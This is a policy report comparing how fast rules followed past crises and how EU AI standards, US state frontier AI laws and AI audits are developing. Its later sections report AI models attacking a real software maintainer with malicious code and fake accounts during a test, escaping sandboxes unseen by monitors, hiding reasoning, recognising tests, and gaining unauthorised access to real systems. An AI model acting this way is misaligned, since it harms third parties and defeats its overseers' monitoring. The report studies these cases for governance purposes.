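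A Chatham House study uses desk research and expert interviews to compare the 2008 financial crisis, COVID-19 and WannaCry, a ransomware attack in May 2017. Chatham House chose the three events because they differed in scale and in the kind of response they drew.

WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It locked files and demanded payment in bitcoin. In Britain it disrupted more than a third of the National Health Service's trusts, the bodies that run hospitals, and cost the health service £92 million. An independent researcher stopped WannaCry that evening by buying an internet domain name. Britain then centralised its response to cyber emergencies, but governments agreed on little internationally because no institution had jurisdiction over such attacks.

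Chatham House attributes the success of the response to the 2008 financial crisis to four conditions: the harm hit all the major economies, institutions already existed, people understood the causes, and a few officials had the authority to act quickly. During COVID-19, governments argued about where the virus came from, many people distrusted experts, and WHO could not enforce anything. Chatham House concludes that even a disaster that kills millions may not produce lasting international rules.

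Three cases cannot show that these conditions are necessary. Four conditions, each either met or not, can combine in sixteen ways, so three cases leave at least thirteen combinations untested. Chatham House judges that the response to the financial crisis met all four, so that case cannot show which of them mattered. The researchers also knew how each response had turned out when they judged whether it met the conditions. The conditions are best read as hypotheses, and Chatham House itself says that its chapter is not a comprehensive audit of crises.

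Chernobyl is a useful test of these conditions because Chatham House mentions it only briefly. An agency already existed, and Soviet scientists gave a detailed account of the accident in Vienna that August. But the accident affected the Soviet Union and its European neighbours far more than the United States or Japan, and nobody had emergency powers over the negotiations. The notification treaty was still the fastest binding response in the table, which suggests that a narrow rule can succeed under worse conditions than a broad one.

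The financial crisis fits the conditions less well than the study suggests. In January 2011, the American commission that investigated it published a majority report and two dissents, which disagreed about the causes. Congress had passed Dodd-Frank six months earlier. Lawmakers evidently didn't need to agree on the causes to act, although a clearer understanding of them might have led to better rules.

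The first ozone convention shows that an international agreement does not strictly require a crisis. There is better evidence, including Bennett's study of arms treaties, for the weaker claim that a shock can speed up work already under way. That claim fits Chatham House's own advice to invest in AI safety institutes, technical networks and frameworks negotiated in advance, so that governments have something ready to activate.

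#### A crisis that comes too late

Relying on a crisis is especially risky during a takeoff. Suppose a five-year takeoff starts in January 2028 and a disaster happens in January 2030. A duty to report accidents could apply by July 2030 if governments moved as fast as they did after Chernobyl. But a broad set of safety rules would begin to apply only in spring 2035 if it took as long as the first part of Basel III, more than two years after the takeoff ended.

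The disaster could also be the outcome that the rules were meant to prevent. People can write new rules after a banking crisis, but they might not be able to if an AI system permanently escaped human control. A smaller accident could give governments a useful warning, but only if it happened early enough and resembled the greater danger. For example, an AI-enabled attack on hospitals might lead to better hospital computer security without changing the race to build superintelligence.

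#### Rules written in a hurry

Writing rules quickly has drawbacks even when they arrive in time. Chatham House points out that poorer countries suffered from the financial crisis but had little say in the rules that followed, because rich countries dominated the institutions that wrote them. Emergency powers can also outlast the emergency. After an AI disaster, the people with the most technical knowledge might work for the company that caused it, and a government in a hurry might let them write much of the law.

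But taking longer does not reliably produce better rules. Regulators spent many years on the last part of Basel III, and banks used that time to argue for weaker requirements. WHO's members have spent years on their annex and still disagree on basic terms. The better way to avoid haste is to write and test rules before anyone needs them, as the IAEA did with its accident guidelines. That would also leave more time to consult countries that usually have no say.

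### The AI incidents of 2026

Two developments in 2026 might look like the beginning of such a shock. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. During the test, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute had left internet access on and cyber safeguards off. Its October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), said that no harm had resulted.

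The failure in the report is serious because the model targeted someone unconnected with the test. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often. When asked separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much safer they are outside a test.

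The incident was a weak political shock. It had no victims to attract public attention, and its cause is still partly unclear. A nuclear engineer might call it a near miss, which can teach specialists a great deal but seldom gives a government reason to accept trade-offs it had recently refused.

The autumn's cyberattacks have done more damage. On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers using AI had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). These attacks meet some of Chatham House's conditions better than the July test does, because they affect many countries and each major power already has agencies that deal with such attacks.

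The cause of AI-assisted attacks is also familiar, which may make them less likely to trigger AI rules. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considers the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. According to the Centre, good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. A government that accepts this has less reason to limit AI models' capabilities and will probably spend more on cybersecurity, much as Britain reformed its cyber response after WannaCry.

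Neither development had led to a binding international rule by early December, whereas governments adopted two treaties within five months of Chernobyl. The comparison is a little unfair, because Chernobyl spread radioactive material across Europe and the July test harmed nobody. It may also be too early to judge, since historians can identify a trigger only in hindsight and may later trace an AI treaty to the attacks of autumn 2026.

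The closest parallel to the notification treaty so far is the voluntary Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November. Its signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the Call sets no deadlines, and the United States and China did not sign. To make this promise binding, governments would have to agree on which incidents count, whom to tell and how soon. The IAEA had answered much the same questions about nuclear accidents in its guidelines more than a year before Chernobyl.

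## The EU AI Act and its technical standards

The European Union began to regulate AI before any disaster forced it to. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act became the first comprehensive law on AI. But companies will not have to follow its rules for high-risk AI until December 2027, partly because the technical standards that explain how to comply are late.

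| Rule | Trigger | Decision | Entry into force | Operation | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: listed high-risk uses | April 2021: Commission's proposal | June 2024 | August 2024 | December 2027 at the earliest | Over 6½ years |
| AI Act: high-risk AI in regulated products | April 2021: Commission's proposal | June 2024 | August 2024 | August 2028 at the earliest | Over 7 years |
| AI Act: general-purpose models | November 2022: release of ChatGPT | June 2024 | August 2024 | August 2025: duties begin | 2¾ years |
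| Code of practice for general-purpose models | August 2024: Act enters into force | July 2025 | Voluntary | August 2025 | 1 year |
| First harmonised standard | May 2023: Commission's request | July 2026 | Voluntary | October 2026: legal effect begins | Nearly 3½ years |

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but each set of duties applies from its own later date. No single event prompted the high-risk rules, so their lead time here starts with the proposal, although officials had already been working on it for some time.

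### The late addition of general-purpose models

The Commission's proposal regulated AI mainly by what people use it for. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring, and put strict duties on high-risk uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists high-risk uses such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan.

This approach did not suit the model behind ChatGPT, because people can use it for almost anything. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, added a chapter on general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPTs and Google's Gemini. The chapter's duties took effect in August 2025, and enforcement began a year later.

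The negotiators could respond to ChatGPT this quickly because they already had a bill to amend. If the Commission had proposed a new law on the day of ChatGPT's release, and legislators had taken as long as they did over the AI Act, they would have adopted it around January 2026.

### How Europe makes a harmonised standard

The Act requires a high-risk system to be accurate enough for its purpose, but does not say how to measure accuracy or what score is good enough. European standards bodies work out these details in harmonised standards, which turn legal duties into technical instructions.

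The Commission starts the process with a formal request. For the AI Act, it asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, gave the work to JTC 21, a joint committee they had set up in June 2021. Its experts come from companies, universities and civil society, and join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not write the standards.

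When a draft is ready, national bodies comment and vote on it in a stage called the public enquiry. The committee deals with the comments, and the national bodies normally vote again on the final text. After publication, the Commission checks whether the standard matches the law. If it does, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

A cited standard gives companies a "presumption of conformity". The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. Suppose a company sells software that sorts job applications. If the company follows a cited standard on quality management, a regulator must presume that the company meets the Act's quality-management duties unless it can show otherwise. The presumption covers only the duties the standard addresses, so the company would still have to show separately that its software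 was accurate. A company that doesn't follow the standard can still comply, but it has to prove that its own method is good enough.

### One standard in 41 months

So far only one standard, EN 18286, has completed the whole process. It covers the quality management system that a provider of high-risk AI must have, meaning its procedures for designing, testing, documenting and monitoring its products.

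| Stage | Date for EN 18286 |
|---|---|
| Commission's request | May 2023 |
| Public enquiry | 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 |
| Close of final vote | 11 June 2026 |
| Publication | July 2026 |
| Citation in the Official Journal | 14 October 2026 |

About 29 of the 41 months had passed before the draft was ready for public comment, so most of the delay came while experts were trying to agree on a text. The formal steps afterwards took less than a year. The enquiry dates come from Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the vote from iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and the citation from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

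The Commission originally wanted all the standards by April 2025. When the committee missed that deadline, the Commission extended it to August 2025, and the committee missed that too. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the Commission's own Joint Research Centre, had warned in 2024 that the work was running late. Experts had struggled to agree even on which standards to write and what each should cover.

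Much of the subject was also new to the committee. International AI standards mostly help an organisation protect its own objectives, whereas the AI Act protects other people. A bank might consider a lending system safe because it makes money, even if it wrongly refuses loans to people from certain districts. The committee therefore could not simply copy the international texts. In 2024 it declined to develop two key standards jointly with the international bodies ISO and IEC, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024).

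In autumn 2025 the standards organisations took emergency measures. They stopped accepting most new projects, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes, and asked a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. They also allowed the committee to skip the final vote on any draft that did well in the public enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) gives a new target of the last quarter of 2026. If the committee skips a vote, it will address the enquiry comments in the next version.

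Drafting had taken most of the time, so the small drafting group was probably the more useful measure, but it was not enough to meet the target comfortably. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed the standards on risk management, human oversight, datasets and cybersecurity as in development in July. By late October, EN 18286 was still the only harmonised standard that had appeared.

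### How late standards delayed the law

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the Act. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) would have tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards, but Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Parliament adopted the final text on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, 2026). The Council followed on 29 June, according to the law firm Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties would have begun.

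| Rule | Old date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

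The omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models. It moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules and into separate machinery legislation, and relaxed companies' duty to train staff in AI. If a company put a high-risk system on the market before the new dates, it can keep selling that system without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

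The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the late standards as a reason for the new dates. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so the duties could legally have applied without them. But companies would have had to guess what regulators would accept, and might have had to redo the work once the standards appeared. The regulation also cites member states' delays in setting up the authorities that enforce the Act, so the original date might have been postponed even if the standards had been ready on time.

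The new date leaves little room for further delay. EN 18286 took eleven and a half months from the start of its public enquiry to citation. A draft that entered its enquiry in mid-December 2026 and moved at the same speed would gain legal effect at the end of November 2027, a few days before the duties begin, leaving companies almost no time to adapt. Legislators could postpone the duties again, as the EU did with the Basel III trading rules.

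The legal scholar Raposo, in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), dismisses most of the changes as cosmetic. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk AI and that the EU has only gained time. The delay does give the standards committee a chance to finish, but it doesn't speed up work on the next set of standards.

The omnibus also shows that the EU can legislate quickly. It took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force, compared with more than three years for the original Act. The new ban on sexual images applied less than six months after Parliament's vote. The ban is narrow, and the legislators did not wait for a technical standard. They required "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and gave examples, such as training a model to refuse such requests and filtering its output. That wording lets a regulator act against an obvious offender, but an honest company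 has to judge how much protection is enough.

### Three quicker routes

#### The code of practice

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began before any standard for them existed. To fill the gap, independent experts wrote a code of practice, with comments from companies, researchers and campaign groups. They finished it in under a year and published it in July 2025, a few weeks before the duties began.

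The code is less precise than a standard should be. One commitment covers who in a company is responsible for systemic risks, the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. The company must assign four responsibilities, which the code calls risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. It must also promote a "healthy risk culture". More than a year later, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) was still working out how to interpret this commitment. It found that the assignment of responsibilities most needed clarification, and provided a detailed checklist for companies.

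The code also has less legal force. A company can use it to show how it meets its duties, but following the code does not give the company a presumption of conformity. The omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve such codes through a formal legal act, on the grounds that their legal effect was too limited to need one.

The code also did not need anyone's formal consent. National standards bodies did not vote on it, and companies can refuse to sign it, as Meta did in July 2025. A company that refuses must still meet the Act's duties, but regulators then have no agreed description of how it will do so.

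#### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023, before the AI Act became law. The standard describes a management system for AI, including who makes decisions about AI in an organisation and how the organisation reviews its own work. An outside auditor can certify that a company follows the standard.

ISO/IEC 42001 does not match the EU's legal requirements because ISO and IEC could write it without waiting for the EU to settle them. The Commission's FAQ says the standard's goals and definitions differ from those of the Act's quality management system, which is why the Commission asked for EN 18286. BSI (2026), Britain's national standards body, points out that ISO/IEC 42001 has no counterpart to the Act's requirement for a strategy for complying with the law. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives a company no presumption of conformity with the Act, though the company may be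 better organised than one without a certificate.

The standard had broad international support, and companies outside Europe can use it too. Its main drawback was a lack of detail. It covers how an organisation manages AI in general, so a company could meet it without showing that any particular AI system was safe.

#### Guidance from government AI institutes

Government AI institutes can publish even faster, because they don't need a vote by national bodies or a new law. The United States announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. By July 2024 the institute had published draft guidance on how developers could prevent the misuse of powerful models, and it issued a revised draft in January 2025. Britain's institute took about three months to publish its analysis of the July 2026 test in which an AI model attacked a real software project.

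Guidance from these institutes keeps more technical detail than the other quick routes, because their staff test advanced models themselves, but it has much less legal force. It is voluntary, and companies that ignore it face no fine, unlike those that break the new US state laws on frontier AI. The guidance also depends on the government of the day. In June 2025, the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the American institute's name.

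### Whether a slow standard is worth the wait

Supporters of the European process argue that a standard has to be precise enough for an auditor to check. Two auditors given the instruction "test the system carefully" could reach opposite conclusions about the same product. The Joint Research Centre wanted clear criteria for choosing tests and judging the results, and pointed out that a document containing only recommendations cannot give a presumption of conformity. Such criteria take longer to write than general statements of intent.

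A slow process also lets more people influence the standards. CEN-CENELEC say JTC 21 has the widest participation of any European work on AI standards, with small firms, researchers and campaign groups alongside large companies. Their agreement should make a standard harder to challenge later, and fairer to people who never chose to use the AI system.

Outsiders cannot easily check how balanced this participation is. In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, asked the Commission which organisations the experts worked for and requested the minutes of one working group. It also complained about the process to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. In November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).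 The slow process has therefore not fully earned the public trust that is supposed to justify it, and faster drafting by a small group could make that trust harder to earn.

The third argument is that a good standard lasts. EN 18286 may well last, because a company will need to document its tests and investigate complaints whatever kind of AI it sells. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a general framework for organisations in any sector.

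This argument is weaker for frontier AI. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the European think tank CFG, warns that if AI speeds up its own development, rules could become obsolete within months of taking effect. Standards are already struggling to keep up with AI's current pace. In July 2026, more than three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, ISO and IEC were still drafting their guidance on the risks of generative AI.

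A standard that requires a company to choose suitable tests and record the results could last for decades, but it lets the company decide which tests are suitable. If the standard prescribes the tests instead, it is more useful to a regulator but becomes outdated much faster. When the Commission made its request in May 2023, a sensible test for a leading model might have checked whether its answers were accurate or offensive. That test would not have revealed that a model could create fake accounts to pressure a software developer, as one did in July 2026.

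The Act's rules for general-purpose models matter most during a takeoff, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for these models. If it did so in January 2027 and the work took as long as EN 18286, the first standard would gain legal effect in June 2030, more than halfway through a five-year takeoff that began in 2027. On the same timeline, the experts would finish most of the text by mid-2029. The standard would therefore describe AI systems at least a year old when it took effect, and during a takeoff AI could design their replacements within a year.

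## Audits: from Sarbanes-Oxley to frontier AI laws

An audit is a check by outsiders on what a company has told the public or a regulator. Audits can begin before technical standards are complete, because an auditor can check whether a company does what it has promised. The United States had a new kind of compulsory audit running within three years of the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002. The first compulsory audits of frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models, are due in Illinois in 2028.

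| Rule | Trigger | Decision | Entry into force | Operation | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley: oversight board | December 2001: Enron's bankruptcy | July 2002 | July 2002 | 2003: first inspections | About 1½ years |
| Sarbanes-Oxley: audits of internal controls | December 2001 | July 2002 | July 2002 | From November 2004 | 3 years |
| Sarbanes-Oxley: full inspections in China and Hong Kong | December 2001 | July 2002 | July 2002 | September 2022 | Nearly 21 years |
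| Company safety frameworks | November 2022: release of ChatGPT | September 2023 | Voluntary | September 2023 | 10 months |
| Seoul commitments | November 2022 | May 2024 | Voluntary | February 2025: frameworks due | 2¼ years |
| California's SB 53 | November 2022 | September 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 | Just over 3 years |
| New York's RAISE Act | November 2022 | December 2025 | January 2027 | January 2027 at the earliest | Just over 4 years |
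| Illinois's SB 315: audits | November 2022 | July 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 at the earliest | Just over 5 years |

No single event led to the American AI laws, so their lead times are measured from the release of ChatGPT, like those of the EU's rules on general-purpose models. Measured from the first company framework instead, the lead time for Illinois's law is a little over four years.

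### Three years from Enron

Enron, a Texas energy company that had hidden its debts in outside partnerships, filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts and in 2000 had earned more from Enron for consulting and other work than for the audit. Reform looked likely to stall in the Senate until late June 2002, when the telephone company WorldCom admitted that it had misreported nearly $4 billion of costs. President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July.

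The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect and discipline the firms that audit listed companies. Until then, the profession had largely policed itself, with firms reviewing each other's work. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, declared the board ready in April 2003, and the board began limited inspections of the four largest firms that year.

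The Act also required auditors to give an opinion on each company's internal controls, the routines that prevent errors and fraud in its accounts. For example, a company might require a second person to approve every large payment. The board adopted a standard for these audits in March 2004, and large companies had to have such an audit for any financial year that ended on or after 15 November 2004.

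Three years was enough because almost everything the auditors needed already existed. The Securities and Exchange Commission dated from 1934, and listed companies already paid large accounting firms to audit them every year. Auditors had been reporting on the internal controls of large banks since 1993. The profession had also already spent five years developing agreed criteria for good controls. A commission on financial fraud called for common guidance in 1987, and a group of accounting bodies published it in 1992, nine years before Enron failed.

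Some parts of the reform went badly or slowly. Companies complained about the cost of the new audits, and in 2007 the board replaced its first standard with a simpler one. Regulators repeatedly postponed the audits for small companies, and Congress exempted those companies permanently in 2010.

Inspections took longest to arrange in China. The Act covers any firm, anywhere, that audits a company listed in the United States, but the Chinese government would not give the board's inspectors full access to audit papers, citing sovereignty and state secrets. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would ban trading in a company's shares if the board could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. The two governments reached an agreement in August 2022, inspectors began work in Hong Kong in September, and in December the board announced that it had full access for the first time.

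The threat worked because Chinese companies wanted American investors' money. An American state trying to audit an AI developer in Beijing would have much less to threaten it with.

### From company promises to state laws

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. In such a framework, a company names the capabilities it considers dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. It describes how it will test for them and what safeguards it will add if a model has them. OpenAI published one that December and Google DeepMind the following May. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. Several missed the deadline, and nobody could penalise them.

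In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual independent audits from 2026, two years before Illinois will require them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder bill, SB 53, which makes large developers publish and follow a safety framework but does not require independent audits.

New York and Illinois then passed laws that follow the same pattern. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's guide, compares the three states' laws.

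| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | From January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from January 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

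All three laws address catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The main duties apply to companies that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have developed a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

That threshold already looks dated, because by Kaplan's figures most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below it. A company with one model above the threshold still has to publish a framework, but some duties, such as the report due before a release, apply only to the models above it. As algorithms improve, more of the important models could fall below the threshold.

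### Whether Congress will override the states

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the three state laws as essentially a national framework, created without action from Congress. That was still the case in early December 2026, despite several attempts in Congress to change it.

In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, it would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

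Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It also includes independent audits, and would set uniform national rules to avoid a patchwork of state ones (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Anthropic circulated its own draft, which Mowshowitz thought would displace so much state law that passing it was not clearly better than passing nothing (*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026).

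Congress had enacted none of these by early December, and any bill it has not passed lapses when a new Congress meets in January 2027. But a federal law passed during 2027 could still cancel the Illinois audits before the first one takes place, or replace them with more frequent ones. Illinois officials can accept compliance with a federal standard in place of the state's own if they judge the two substantially equivalent.

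### What an Illinois auditor will check

Suppose a company's framework requires it to test every new model for the ability to help make a biological weapon, and requires a named executive to approve the results before release. An auditor can find out when the company ran the test, who saw the results and whether the executive signed before release. This is a procedural audit, similar to what accountants have done with internal controls since 2004. A substantive audit would assess whether the model is safe, so the auditor would need to know whether the test could detect the ability and whether the model had deliberately done badly on it.

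Illinois requires a procedural audit. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the managers responsible for safety have real authority. The developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, but can require the auditor to read sensitive documents on its premises without taking notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

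The Act requires a company to follow its own framework, so the auditor will largely check the company against rules it wrote itself. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, makes this point while welcoming the law. A company could therefore make its audit easier to pass by promising less. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety campaigner whose criticisms Mowshowitz reproduces, complains that Anthropic has already dropped its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about risk, and has written a second, weaker framework with nothing binding on models it uses only internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends both changes as necessary flexibility. Illinois does limit how quietly a company can weaken its framework, because the framework must cover certain topics and the company must publish any material change with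 its reasons.

#### Finding the auditors

Few organisations are qualified to carry out the audits. Latham & Watkins notes that accounting firms may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may have no experience of formal audits or may not be independent enough. According to Tech Jack Solutions, the technology trade group CCIA objected to the bill, arguing that no credible independent audit industry exists yet.

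A lack of independence ruined Arthur Andersen. Illinois bars the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the company from tying payment to the result. But the company still picks and pays the auditor, and Illinois has no equivalent of the accounting oversight board to inspect auditors.

METR, the best-known outside evaluator, shows how hard the standard would be to meet. It has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few people for the job, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but they don't show that its findings are wrong, and it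 has published unflattering ones.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the closest thing so far to a substantive audit. The first accompanied *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which the company published that October as practice for later reports. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February 2026 report, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low.

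The most important review so far, published in October 2026, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their developer did not intend). In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

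A verdict that a model is safe mainly because its capabilities are limited cannot last long in a takeoff. If the next model is much more capable, that reason no longer applies, and the evaluators have to rely on safeguards and tests they already consider inadequate.

The review also shows how much an outside assessment can depend on material the public never sees. Anthropic left some examples out of the published version of its report. Jurkovic and colleagues read them in the internal version and came to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But the review was a "relatively lightweight" exercise based on a single document, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, though it made no redactions.

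METR has had much better access to Anthropic since 15 October. Six of its staff can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic can still redact confidential facts, as it did in METR's November assessment of how fast AI was accelerating the company's research.

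A second November document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows why procedure and substance can be hard to separate. The evaluators agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold in Anthropic's policy. Crossing a threshold changes which safeguards a company has promised. To answer the seemingly procedural question of whether a company applied the right safeguards, an Illinois auditor might therefore need to make a scientific judgement that experts dispute.

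### Models that are harder to watch

Auditors of AI have an advantage that accountants lack, because many models write out their reasoning before they act. A company can have another AI system read this reasoning, along with a record of the model's actions, and raise an alarm if something looks wrong. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduces the institute's May 2026 study, based on 25 expert interviews, of how this kind of oversight might get worse. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties this oversight depends on were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

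The institute measured the difficulty of the mathematics problems that models could solve without writing any working. The best model it had tested earlier could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about six minutes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The more a model can work out without writing, the less its written reasoning reveals to a monitor. Recent models were also better at leaving a particular subject out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

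In another experiment, the researchers told models to escape from a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. The monitor saw only the models' actions. In the weakest simulated sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But it refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about one run in six overall. The researchers tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

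People asked the models to misbehave in these tests, so the results don't measure how often a model would do so unasked. Monitoring still catches a good deal. But the institute saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself, and UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as "poorly understood".

A company might promise to monitor everything its models do inside the company, and an auditor could truthfully confirm every year that it had kept the promise, even as the monitor caught less and less. Tests before release have a similar weakness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) admits that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If models behave better when they recognise a test, a clean result is weak evidence of how they behave in ordinary use.

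### Whether to start before the methods are ready

Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks much of the talk about "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety is premature. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to confirm or disprove. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, and a model that does well on an alignment test may simply have learnt to pass it. Cotra wants outsiders to work more like scientists, by forming hypotheses and finding ways to test them, and to publish as much of the evidence as they can. Other researchers could then judge the evaluators too, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one.

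This is a stronger argument against relying on the conclusions of early audits than against letting auditors in. An investigator of the kind Cotra describes needs access to transcripts, internal systems and staff, which a legal right to audit could provide. But under the Illinois law, the public will see only a summary and a redacted report, which is a design flaw for this purpose.

Preparing material for an outsider can itself turn up problems. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that, while collecting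 material for METR, staff came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

The fourth case was found after a request for records, when someone noticed that some were missing. This didn't require a theory of AI alignment. Under the Illinois definition of a critical safety incident, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so Anthropic might not have had to report any of the four cases, though an auditor could still ask about them.

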